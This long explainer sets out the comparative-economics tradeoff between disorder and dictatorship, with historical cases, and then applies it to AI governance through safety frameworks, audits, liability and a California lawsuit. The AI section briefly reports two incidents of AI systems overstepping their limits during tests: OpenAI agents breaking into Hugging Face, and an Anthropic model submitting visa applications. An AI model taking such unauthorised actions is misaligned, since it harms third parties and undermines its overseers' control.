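# The tradeoff between disorder and dictatorship in choosing AI governance institutions

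## What is the tradeoff between disorder and dictatorship?

The tradeoff between disorder and dictatorship is an idea from comparative economics, the field that compares how societies organise their economies. Private parties can rob, cheat and injure one another (disorder), but a state strong enough to stop them is also strong enough to rob and injure people itself (dictatorship). Any institution for controlling business leaves some of both harms, so a society choosing an institution is choosing a mixture of the two.

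In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) modeled this idea in a single diagram. They rank four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives the state: private ordering (reputation, competition, contracts and industry bodies), litigation, regulation and state ownership. Their examples come from courts, railways and stock markets, but governments face the same choice over advanced AI.

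Thomas Hobbes wrote about this problem long before the diagram existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), he described life without a common power as a war of every man against every man, in which nobody farms, builds or sails because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. His remedy was a sovereign with undivided power. One objection is that subjects would be at the mercy of whoever held that power. Hobbes replied that the worst any government does to its people is "scarce sensible" next to the miseries of civil war.

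Montesquieu was less forgiving. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that all experience shows that people with power abuse it until they meet a limit. He also thought monarchy held back commerce, because merchants under a monarch distrust public affairs, while those in republics feel sure of what they already own and take on great enterprises. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US constitution as an answer to both dangers. The framers had to give the government enough power to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". They hoped to do this by dividing power among departments whose members had reasons to resist one another.

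### The two losses

In the 2003 model, disorder means the social losses from private parties taking from or harming others. Djankov and colleagues list banditry, murder, theft, broken agreements, monopoly pricing and torts (wrongs, such as careless injury, for which the victim can sue). They also include private interference with public institutions, such as a company bribing or threatening a judge to escape a penalty.

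Dictatorship means the social losses that the state and its agents cause through killing, taxation or the seizure of property. It also covers harm that favoured private parties do through the state, as when a regulator helps established firms keep out new competitors. The word is a little misleading, because it does not refer to a type of regime. A democracy suffers losses from dictatorship if its licensing board protects incumbents, and rampant street crime counts as disorder even in an autocracy.

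Corruption is hard to classify because it can be either disorder or dictatorship. If a factory owner pays an inspector to overlook a dangerous machine, the bribe is disorder, because the owner is escaping a penalty he deserves. But if an official invents a pointless permit to sell exemptions from it, the bribe is dictatorship, because the harm starts with the rule. Classifying a bribe therefore requires judging the rule behind it, and two people who disagree about whether a permit protects anyone will classify the same payment differently.

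### The frontier

The diagram has losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis. The origin, where both are zero, is an imaginary world of perfectly secure property. The axes measure losses to society, which can differ greatly from the sums that change hands. For example, if a tax raises a billion dollars for useful roads, the loss is whatever the tax destroys or discourages, not the billion dollars. Both axes use the same unit so that the two losses can be added together or traded against each other.

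Each institution is a point on this diagram. Djankov and colleagues treat a rule and its enforcement together, though economists usually separate them, so the point for a law reflects what happens when real officials apply it to real firms. Their example is a Russian antitrust agency. Some monopolists will escape the law or bribe the agency to let them, so some disorder remains. The agency also adds dictatorship, because other monopolists will use it to block competitors and some officials will extort honest firms. A proposal to regulate therefore has to account for the harm done by the regulator the country would actually get.

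The institutional possibility frontier is the curve of institutions under which a given society, or one sector of it, can reduce disorder only by accepting more dictatorship. An institution above the curve is wasteful because some alternative would reduce the losses from either disorder or dictatorship without increasing the losses from the other.

The authors assume that the curve is convex, meaning that it bows in toward the origin. The first bit of state power (a court, say) removes a lot of disorder, and each further bit removes less. Economists usually assume diminishing returns like these, but the authors admit that the assumption need not hold. Their counterexample is price controls, which raise dictatorship by letting agencies set prices selectively and politically, and raise disorder by encouraging bribery and queues. The example doesn't quite fit, because by their own definition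 a policy that makes both losses worse is not on the curve. Their broader point still holds, which is that if part of the curve bulges outward, the best institution will never lie on the bulge.

If *D* is the losses from dictatorship and *f(D)* is the disorder that remains at that point on the curve, the best institution for society minimises the total, *D + f(D)*. Where the curve is smooth, the minimum comes where *f′(D) = −1*, so that one more unit of dictatorship removes exactly one unit of disorder. Extra state power lowers the total up to that point and raises it beyond.

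On the diagram, each downward-sloping 45-degree line joins points with the same total harm. The efficient choice is the point where the curve just touches one of these lines, because total harm is lowest there. Using a 45-degree line involves a value judgement, that harm from officials and harm from private parties count equally. Someone who thought abuse by the state was worse in itself would tilt the line and so choose a weaker state.

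The closer the curve lies to the origin, the better a society can do. Djankov and colleagues call what determines this location civic capital, roughly the capacity of people to cooperate. Sweden, they write, could try extreme laissez-faire or experiment with socialism and still get decent results, whereas Albania could strike a perfect balance and its people's property would remain insecure. They trace civic capital to causes including culture, ethnic division and education. Technology also matters because, as production grows in scale and people interact faster, private parties get more chances to take from others, which pushes the curve outward and changes its slope. In an earlier working-paper version, Djankov and colleagues concede that the concept of civic capital is "somewhat vague". They treat the curve's location as fixed for most decisions about how to control business.

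The slope of the curve is the amount of disorder that one more unit of dictatorship removes, and it determines which institution is efficient. A steep curve favours a stronger state. The authors expect the curve to be steeper where government is effective and open and the press is free, because officials given more power do less damage with it under those conditions. They expect it to be flatter in sectors where competition already works and the parties have similar resources, because the state has less disorder to remove.

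In these terms, Hobbes believed that the curve was steep nearly all the way along, so even absolute rule was worth the abuse that came with it. Madison instead tried to move the curve itself by dividing government, which was meant to control private harm equally well with less abuse by officials.

### Getting companies to tell the truth

Djankov and colleagues explain the four strategies with one example, a company selling new shares to the public. The company knows more about its condition than the buyers do, and it may prefer to withhold bad news.

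Under private ordering, no public body intervenes. The company tells the truth because it will want to raise money again, or because its underwriter, the bank that sells the shares, has a reputation to protect. The main strength of this approach is that there are no public enforcers for politicians to pressure or rivals to bribe. It can work very well among people like diamond traders, who deal with one another repeatedly, have roughly similar resources and keep order with very little help from the state. The working paper by Djankov and colleagues points out that share issues are close to the opposite case, with few repeat dealings and huge inequalities of power. A promoter who plans to sell one worthless issue and disappear has no reputation to lose. Private enforcement can also take ugly forms, with the mafia as the extreme case.

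Litigation adds a judge. Investors who think the company cheated them sue under general contract or tort law, and the court decides whether the company gave false information or left out something important. This brings in only a little state power, since the rules may come from custom or earlier judgments and the government usually has no interest in who wins. But the stronger party often wins even when the other side deserves to. A rich defendant can legally hire better lawyers and drag out the case, or illegally bribe or threaten the judge. Both are forms of subversion, in which powerful private parties bend courts or regulators in their favor.

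Governments can make courts harder to subvert by writing detailed codes that leave judges less discretion, or by making judges state employees whose careers depend on resisting outside pressure. Both reforms reduce disorder but give the state more say over verdicts. Litigation and regulation therefore lie on a continuum, though libertarians may draw a sharp line between judges and regulators.

Private enforcement of public rules falls in that space. The state specifies what a company must disclose, and investors sue if it fails to do so. Their case is much easier to prove because they only have to show that the law required a particular fact and that the prospectus omitted it, not that the company was negligent in some general sense. The judge is also harder to sway, because ruling for the company would mean excusing an omission that the statute plainly describes. The weakness is that whoever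 writes the rules can write them to favor friends. Some historians interpret early US factory-safety rules as an effort by large firms to impose costs on smaller rivals.

Some evidence from the market in the example supports this intermediate form. *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2006) compared 49 countries and found strong evidence that stock markets benefit from mandatory disclosure and from liability rules that help investors sue, but little evidence that they benefit from public enforcement. In 2009, Jackson and Roe began measuring public enforcement by the resources behind it, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), studies since 2006 have produced evidence against the finding on public enforcement. The case for letting investors sue over specific rules still stands, but the 2006 study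 is weak support for doing without an agency.

With regulation, an agency writes the disclosure rules, inspects the company's books and punishes violations itself. It can employ specialists who recognize a misleading prospectus, and it can act before anyone has lost money, which a court generally cannot. The authors also argue that regulators are harder to subvert than judges. Judges are supposed to be indifferent to the outcome, which makes them easy to persuade, whereas the state can reward regulators for pursuing a definite goal. But regulators can also serve their own ambitions or fall under the influence of the industry they supervise, and then use their powers to protect incumbents instead of investors.

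Under state ownership, the most complete form of government control, the government takes over the inspection, disclosure and sale of a company's shares. Private issuers can no longer deceive investors, but every firm that needs capital depends on officials to get it. Djankov and colleagues point to the poor record of public enterprises, and to the socialist economies, where the ruling party used economic policy to keep itself in power.

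Real markets mix these strategies, often combining competition, lawsuits and a regulatory agency. The four categories mainly help us ask what a little more state power would achieve.

### When to give the state more power

The authors' rule for moving along the curve is that a society needs regulation only where disorder is too great for private ordering and courts to handle, so the burden of proof is on those who favor intervention. They write that the case for regulation is strongest where there is severe "inequality of weapons" between the parties to a transaction. The clear example is a small investor facing a large issuer, and another is perhaps a worker facing an employer over safety. By contrast, they see little reason to regulate the entry of new firms into a competitive market.

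Inequality matters because a party who spends enough can subvert justice, according to the model in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003). Courts are easier to subvert than regulators in this model, especially where wealth and political power are very unequal. If both sides can spend similar amounts, a lawsuit is fair and an agency adds mostly cost, but the right to sue gives little protection against an opponent who can spend many times more. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) likewise argues that the case against regulation relies on courts that settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially.

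Much of this argument depends on the claim that regulators resist pressure better than judges do. A company rich enough to overwhelm a court may also be rich enough to overwhelm an agency, in which case unequal weapons are a reason to worry about both. We can use the test to predict when litigation will fail, but whether regulation would do better depends on the agency.

State ownership is harder still to justify, and prisons are the main example. Inmates cannot choose another prison, and they have traditionally had few legal rights, so markets, courts and even regulators could not be counted on to protect them from a private jailer. The argument comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which starts from the fact that no contract can specify everything a good prison does. In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which saves money but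 also lowers quality in ways the contract does not cover. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the damage. A public employee needs the government's approval for changes and gets only part of the benefit, so he has less reason to cut costs at the expense of quality, but also less reason to improve anything. Public management is better when the damage from cost cutting is nearly as large as the savings and there is little scope for useful innovation.

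Prisons seem to fit. Private ones in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. The contracts that Hart and colleagues examined were detailed about food and vague about the use of force. In one comparison in Tennessee, a private prison recorded 214 injuries to inmates and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. But the comparison covered only three prisons, and the state's own report discounted the gap because they may have counted injuries differently. Hart and colleagues claimed only a "plausible theoretical case" against privatisation, strongest for maximum-security prisons. Djankov and colleagues wrote in their working paper that the state "might" properly own prisons and changed this to "should" in the published version, but the evidence fits the earlier wording better.

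In the model, a beating by a prison guard counts as disorder if the guard is private and as dictatorship if the guard is public. Nationalising a prison can therefore eliminate disorder as the model defines it without making inmates any safer. It is an improvement only if the total of disorder and dictatorship falls. The same test applies to the police and the army, which the authors also assign to the state because they judge private control of armed force too dangerous.

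### An invented example

The table below shows the losses in a hypothetical industry. The last column shows the totals for the same industry under a less accountable government, whose officials do twice as much damage with any given power.

| Institution | Losses from dictatorship | Losses from disorder | Total | Total if losses from dictatorship double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
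| Litigation | 10 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Regulation | 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| State ownership | 70 | 15 | 85 | 155 |

Under the more accountable government, regulation is efficient because it has the lowest total, 60. Moving from private ordering to litigation adds 10 units of dictatorship and removes 40 of disorder. Moving from litigation to regulation adds 20 and removes 30, which is still worthwhile. State ownership would add another 40 and remove only 15. Disorder is lowest under state ownership and dictatorship is lowest under private ordering, so minimizing either one alone would lead to a worse choice than regulation.

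If the losses from dictatorship double, moving from litigation to regulation adds 40 units of those losses instead of 20. It still removes only 30 units of losses from disorder, so society should stop at litigation, where the total is 80. The industry is as dangerous as before and regulation would still cut disorder in half, but regulation is no longer worthwhile because the officials are worse.

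Doubling both columns instead makes the totals 200, 140, 120 and 170. Everyone is worse off than in the original case, but regulation is efficient again because each unit of dictatorship removes as much disorder as it originally did. Doubling changes the location but not the slope at each step. A country can therefore be much worse off than another and still have the same best choice.

The table can also be used to work out how bad officials must be before the best choice changes. Multiply the losses from dictatorship by *k*. Total losses are then *30k + 30* under regulation and *10k + 60* under litigation, which are equal at *k = 1.5*. Litigation is best when *k* is between 1.5 and 4. Above 4, even the courts do more harm than they prevent, and private ordering is best. State ownership is best only if *k* is below 0.375, meaning that officials do less than 37.5% of the damage assumed in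 the table. Two people could therefore agree on every figure for disorder in this industry and still disagree about whether to regulate it, if one put *k* at 1.2 and the other at 1.8.

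## Does the historical evidence support the model?

Djankov and colleagues illustrate the model with three episodes: the rise of regulation in the United States, the medieval split between English and French law, and the end of communism in Russia and its neighbours. They also look at the laws European empires brought to their colonies. The American case is the most detailed and supports the model best.

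### American courts and the railroads

Before 1900, Americans took most serious commercial disputes to court. Judges decided who paid for a train wreck, who was liable for poisonous food and whether a railroad could offer rebates to favoured customers. Between the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the country's entry into the First World War in 1917, agencies took over much of this work. A federal commission gained the power to stop railroad rebates and later to set rates. Congress passed laws on food, medicines and meat inspection in 1906, and several states adopted workers' compensation schemes.

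Glaeser and Shleifer attribute the change to the growth of firms. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had assets above $20 million. In 1888, one modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. By 1900, industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year.

The courts coped badly. Families of workers killed on the job received eight months' pay on average, and in about 40 percent of cases they got nothing. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each acquired his own judges and legislators. The New York legislature eventually auctioned its support, and Gould won by bribing more of its members.

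To explain why size matters, Glaeser and Shleifer model a firm deciding whether to pay for safety. Precautions cost *SC*, where *S* is the size of the firm, and reduce the chance of an accident from *P₁* to *P₂*. The fine *F* that makes precautions worthwhile depends on the legal regime:

- Under strict liability the firm pays after any accident, so it takes precautions only if *(P₁ − P₂)F > SC*.
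- Under negligence it pays only if it has an accident after skipping precautions, so the condition is *P₁F > SC*.
- Under regulation an inspector catches a careless firm with probability *p*, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the condition is *pF > SC*.

*p* is assumed to be greater than *P₁* because a missing safety guard is easy to spot, so regulation works with the smallest fine. A small fine matters because the firm can escape any penalty by spending a fixed sum, *X*, on delay, intimidation or political pressure. A fine larger than *X* is therefore useless, and *X* doesn't rise as the firm grows.

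In the invented example below, precautions cost a small firm $1 million and cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. An inspector catches a careless firm half the time, and subversion costs $25 million.

| Size of firm | Smallest fine, regulation | Smallest fine, negligence | Smallest fine, strict liability | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2m | $10m | $20m | All three |
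| 2 | $4m | $20m | $40m | Regulation and negligence |
| 5 | $10m | $50m | $100m | Regulation only |
| 15 | $30m | $150m | $300m | Nothing |

Regulation is crude even when it works, because the inspector cannot tell which firms gain nothing from precautions and so makes every firm pay for them. Courts do better if nobody can subvert them.

In the last row, the firm is big enough to defeat the regulator as well. Glaeser and Shleifer discuss this outcome mainly as a problem for countries with weak law, and they advise those countries to leave even imperfect markets alone. But a firm can also become able to defeat the regulator just by growing, even if officials stay as honest as before. The Progressive reformers seem to have understood this. Breaking up trusts reduced *S*, and a professional civil service that party machines could not control raised *X*.

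The order of events fits the model well. Rival explanations fit the period less well. If industries obtained regulation mainly for their own profit, they should have welcomed it, but Glaeser and Shleifer note that both industry and corrupt politicians fought it hard. The historians mentioned earlier, however, think large firms backed safety rules to burden small rivals. If the aim had been to redistribute money to the poor, a welfare state would have been a more direct route.

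Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of the testimony about bought judges comes from muckrakers, journalists whose magazines thrived by attacking industry. The paper also explains the switch from strict liability to negligence in two different ways. In describing biased courts, it cites a historian who links the negligence rule to judges protecting business from lawsuits. In applying the model, it treats the switch as an efficient response to larger firms. Both explanations could be partly true, but then the switch isn't clear evidence for either.

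The model also has difficulty explaining the timing of regulation, which the authors think came years and possibly decades after it became efficient. They argue that reform had to wait until enough voters worked for railroads and corporations or lived in corrupt cities, and they give some credit to Theodore Roosevelt. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on politics, which their model leaves out.

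The railroads shifted the curve on the frontier diagram outward and made it steeper. Djankov and colleagues concede that both disorder and dictatorship may have been higher after the reforms than in the mid-nineteenth century. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if an industrial America had kept relying on its courts, which cannot be observed.

A comparison from the 1990s comes closer to a test. Poland and the Czech Republic both opened stock markets after communism, at income levels roughly like those of Progressive Era America. The Czech government relied on the courts to protect investors, while Poland copied US securities law and set up an independent commission. According to Glaeser and Shleifer, fraud spread and the Czech market collapsed, while the Polish market grew quickly. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison does let us see what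 followed each choice.

### Medieval judges

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, England came to rely on juries, fairly independent judges and precedent. France chose state-paid judges and automatic review by higher courts, and later added detailed codes. Djankov and colleagues attribute the difference to the power of local magnates. French lords could control any local court, so fair trials required judges backed by the crown. The English king already controlled his country, so juries there were reasonably safe from local lords.

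In the diagram, the French curve is steeper than the English one and lies further out, so France does best with more state power but still ends up with more disorder. The difference in steepness depends on the paper's claim that subjects in both countries were about equally able to restrain their kings. If royal power was more dangerous in France, the French curve need not be steeper.

### Laws carried to colonies

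Most countries' legal systems came from abroad. Napoleon took French law to Spain, Portugal and Holland, and it later spread to Latin America and much of Africa. England took the common law to North America, Australia, India and East Africa. Djankov and colleagues argue that this left many countries with institutions that do not suit them.

They represent each legal system as a straight line from the origin, because it delivers disorder and dictatorship in fixed proportions. Common law delivers proportionately more disorder than French law. A country ends up where the line for its legal system crosses its curve. They assume that poor countries have curves that are further out and flatter, because their officials are less open and less efficient. Such a country needs relatively less state power than France, but French law gives it the same proportions of disorder and dictatorship as France.

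The paper admits that this is "not exactly right". A legal system supplies inputs, such as judges and codes, while the axes measure the resulting losses. The mix-up matters more than the paper suggests, because its argument depends on the same rules doing more harm where officials are worse. If they do, the proportions would change when the law moved from France to a colony.

The evidence comes from cross-country studies by overlapping groups of the same economists. A study of 49 countries found that common-law countries generally protect shareholders better than civil-law countries do, with French-law countries doing especially badly. Later studies counted the steps needed to open a business (85 countries), the procedures in simple court cases (109) and the rules on hiring, hours and firing (85). Countries with French or socialist legal origins regulated all three areas more heavily than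 common-law countries did. Heavier regulation also went with worse results:

- Countries with more entry rules had larger unofficial economies and no measurable gain in product quality.
- Countries with more formal court procedure had higher costs and longer delays, and people did not perceive the courts as fairer.
- Countries with stricter labour rules had larger unofficial economies, higher unemployment and fewer people in the workforce.

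These findings are a good argument for scrapping pointless permits, but they are odd evidence for a tradeoff. If entry rules invite bribery, push business underground and protect nobody, then a country that keeps them is probably above its curve, as with the price controls discussed earlier, yet the diagram places it on the curve.

Legal origin is useful as evidence because colonies rarely chose their law, so present-day conditions can't have caused it. But Aghion, Algan and colleagues point out in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that Europeans who transplanted laws also transplanted beliefs, so a correlation between French law and heavy regulation might reflect the beliefs. Djankov and colleagues themselves raise the related problem that legal origin may affect where the whole curve lies as well as a country's place on it. A study of 71 countries suggests this, since it linked common law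 to constitutional guarantees of judicial independence and to more secure property.

*The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2007) reviews a decade of this research and defends it against several objections. It describes legal origin as highly correlated with a broad range of rules and economic outcomes. The correlation seems solid, but we cannot infer from it which rule a particular country should repeal.

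### Why people who distrust the state want more of it

Aghion, Shleifer and colleagues studied regulation and distrust in up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that you "can't be too careful" in dealing with others. Distrust alone accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business. Their estimate, adjusted for income, education and population, implies that a country where 80 percent of people are distrustful has roughly 77 percent more steps than one where 40 percent are. People in low-trust countries also want more government control, even when they know the government is corrupt.

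This supports the idea that disorder creates a demand for state power, but it also challenges the assumption that the curve is fixed. In Aghion and colleagues' model, families decide whether to raise their children to be civic, and uncivic entrepreneurs harm others, for example by polluting. Where many people are uncivic, voters restrict entry into business, but the officials who run the system come from the same population and take bribes. This makes honest behaviour less rewarding, so fewer families teach it. As a result, a high-trust society can settle into light regulation while an otherwise identical one gets stuck with distrust, heavy regulation and corruption.

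Voters in the second society have reason to want regulation, since control by corrupt officials may be better than no control given how their neighbours behave. But regulation helps to keep trust low, and trust is close to what Djankov and colleagues call civic capital. A society's place on the curve would therefore affect where the curve lies, and the best choice for this year could keep civic capital low for decades.

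The correlation disappears among poor countries, partly because several ex-communist countries combine high distrust with little regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that those countries had not yet reached equilibrium. They interpret the end of communism as a sudden cut in state control in low-trust societies, and present survey evidence that corruption and the demand for government control rose afterwards.

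### Russia and Peru

Djankov and colleagues treat Russia in the 1990s as a sharp move up its curve, with dictatorship falling and disorder rising as the communist state collapsed. The unofficial economy reached perhaps 40 percent of all activity, and regional governments undermined national finances and law. Belarus kept many of its old controls under a personal dictatorship and had less disorder, but it missed the growth that reform brought elsewhere. Eastern Europe did better than either. Djankov and colleagues attribute this to curves nearer the origin, which they explain by a shorter spell of communism, more independent organisations and the prospect of joining the European Community.

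President Yeltsin kept power by making deals, including one that bought the oligarchs' support for the 1996 election. Djankov and colleagues write that many of his policies look like improvements in retrospect, and that by 2000 Russia had emerged as "a democratic, capitalist economy" whose next president could enjoy the benefits of stability. According to Dallago (2003), in *Comparative Economic Systems and the New Comparative Economics*, an earlier draft was more guarded, stating that Russia under Putin was reducing disorder "even at the cost of some growth in dictatorship", a clause the published article omits.

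The paper's final revision dates from July 2003. That October the Russian state arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and by the end of 2004 a state company owned its main production business. Also in 2004, Putin abolished direct elections for regional governors, and constitutional changes in 2020 allowed him to stay in office until 2036.

The bargains of the 1990s may still have been right at the time, since the alternatives might have been worse. But the diagram only adds up losses at one moment. The order that seemed to involve small losses in 2000 also strengthened the people who would choose Russia's next institutions, and the model does not count that harm.

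Peru is a harder case to defend. When Alberto Fujimori became president in 1990, the economy was shrinking and the Shining Path guerrillas were waging a murderous war. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, traded bribes and favours with more than 100 members of the elite and taped the conversations. Djankov and colleagues call this obscene but argue that the deals reduced conflict among the elite and helped to restore order. They conclude that the move from disorder to dictatorship was "probably efficient".

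The paper does not estimate the losses from either disorder or dictatorship in Peru. It would also need to show that Peru could not have restored order without buying off its elite, because an efficient choice must be better than the other available options, not just better than chaos. There is some reason to doubt this, since a police detective unit that predated Fujimori's presidency captured the leader of the Shining Path in 1992 through patient surveillance. In 2009 a Peruvian court convicted Fujimori over killings by an army death squad, and those killings count as losses from dictatorship.

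### Can anyone measure the frontier?

A curve of possible institutions is hard to observe because a country has only one set at a time. Djankov and colleagues never estimate a curve for any country, but infer its position and slope from history, often the same history they want to explain.

The slope of the curve is the easiest part of the model to adjust to fit each case. In medieval France and industrial America, more disorder made the curve steeper, so more state power was efficient. In poor countries the curve is further out but flatter, because officials there are assumed to be worse, so less state power is efficient. But unless someone measures the quality of officials separately, the model can be used to justify either conclusion after the fact. Existing measures of press freedom and bureaucratic quality would help, although they don't show how much disorder a given agency would remove.

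The paper also grants that countries with more civic capital are more likely to choose well. Civic capital then affects both the position of the curve and the choice of a point on it, and these two effects are very difficult to separate in data.

Dallago argues that the approach rationalises past events better than it explains them. He asks why Russia moved so far up its curve, and why market institutions did not shift that curve inward if they were better than Soviet ones. He also objects that the model ignores the cost of moving between institutions. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, regulation lowered total losses from 70 to 60. If those were yearly losses and the changeover cost 50, the reform would take five years to recover that cost.

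Dallago also objects that a powerful domestic group can impose institutions on everyone else, much as a coloniser can. The published article partly answers this in a section on rulers who choose bad institutions to stay in power, though it argues that voting, bargaining and competition among interests often push towards better ones. Dallago still thinks the approach is useful alongside older methods, mainly because it measures reforms against what a country could actually achieve.

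Rosser and Rosser (2009), in *A Critique of the New Comparative Economics*, would go further and study how institutions evolve together with a society's norms and values. They prefer to compare whole clusters of institutions, which makes sense if a regulator's performance depends on the courts, the press and the civil service around it. But a description of clusters gives a government no rule for choosing among them, and the frontier at least provides one.

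More comparisons like the Polish and Czech one would make the rule easier to trust. For example, one could compare American states, which adopted workers' compensation at different times. If Glaeser and Shleifer are right, states should have adopted it earliest where employers had grown most powerful relative to the courts.

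## Where do AI governance regimes fall on the frontier?

No published work appears to apply the institutional possibility frontier to AI by name, so the placements below are inferences from the 2003 definitions. They run from the least state power to the most. Djankov and colleagues treat a rule and its enforcement together, so each placement depends on who can punish a developer, and how. This makes a strict statute a weak institution if it has no inspectors, while a voluntary promise is stronger than it looks if the government can punish a company that breaks it.

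### Promises by developers

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the precautions they would take before going further. These frameworks are close to pure private ordering, because each company writes its own, judges its own compliance and can change the text. They give officials almost no chance to abuse power, but how much disorder they remove depends on how much the company worries about its reputation.

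That fear seems to have some effect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By late August, before anyone had taken it to court, OpenAI had published a report on the incident and said it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring. But in *The case for AI liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) points out that only customers can punish a company by leaving. A catastrophe would mostly hurt third parties, who have no such leverage.

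The White House Accord adds independent audits to companies' internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the four-point plan on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation. The plan had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

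An auditor here lends its reputation to the company's claims, as an underwriter does in a share issue. The weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, but heads a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that former employees of the developers founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups, that some probably still own shares in their old employers, and that the groups need the developers' permission to test anything. This suggests that an auditor with a harsh verdict has a lot to lose.

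A commitment made to a president may not be fully voluntary. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the December dates. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, a dispute described below.

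None of this proves that the companies signed under duress, and they may simply have preferred a pledge to a statute. Still, the accord probably involves more state power than its text suggests. An agency that fines a company has to name the rule it broke, and a court can review the fine, but an administration displeased with a company can let its contract lapse without giving a reason. If companies comply out of fear of losing contracts, the accord could sit above the curve, because a written rule might remove the same disorder with less room for abuse.

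### Suing developers

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes strict liability for AI developers because they impose risks on other people without paying for them. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Weil thinks negligence liability is too weak because courts would ask only whether the company followed established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. A company that must pay regardless has a reason to invent better precautions. He also argues that liability can work while experts still disagree about the risks, whereas a regulator must first settle on an estimate of them.

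This approach needs little state power, but it works poorly when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The first three columns below use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Expected loss to the developer |
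|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

Society does best with the comprehensive measures, which cost $190 million more than the basic ones and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability it takes only the basic measures. The advanced ones would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million.

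Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. On these figures, that helps only a little. If courts treat the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer will spend $50 million on them, because the basic ones would bring a total cost of $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive measures, it will choose the basic ones and accept the liability, because no saving in liability is worth another $190 million. His example therefore supports his broader conclusion that liability alone is inadequate more than it supports negligence as a fix.

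Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and causes each of them $100,000 of harm. Suppose a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while still solvent. Weil also wants legislatures to require insurance, so that developers can't deploy a system until an insurer accepts the risk.

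Weil concedes that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the harm. Here the award would be 200 times the harm. The scheme also fails if a catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first. The railroad cases suggest that defendants might also subvert the courts, since a $2 billion award would justify years of appeals and heavy spending on lobbying. Weil's remedy therefore requires penalties as large as those American courts failed to enforce before 1900, though today's judges are presumably much harder to bribe.

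Ramakrishnan's other objection is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers in their models. A company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence that it knew, which could expose it to punitive damages. This is an old problem with toxic chemicals, but he considers it worse in AI because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability could even favour publishing a model for anyone to download, which is the more dangerous way to release it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps logs that may help victims trace an attack to it, but there may be no logs to find if the model was downloaded.

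He concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate risks, with officials or independent experts checking that they do. In 2024 he had argued in a newspaper that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging. In the model's terms, he thinks the curve has become steeper, so more state power is justified despite its drawbacks.

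### When the state is the plaintiff

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The case is a hybrid because a judge will decide it, as in any lawsuit, but the state attorney general brought it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

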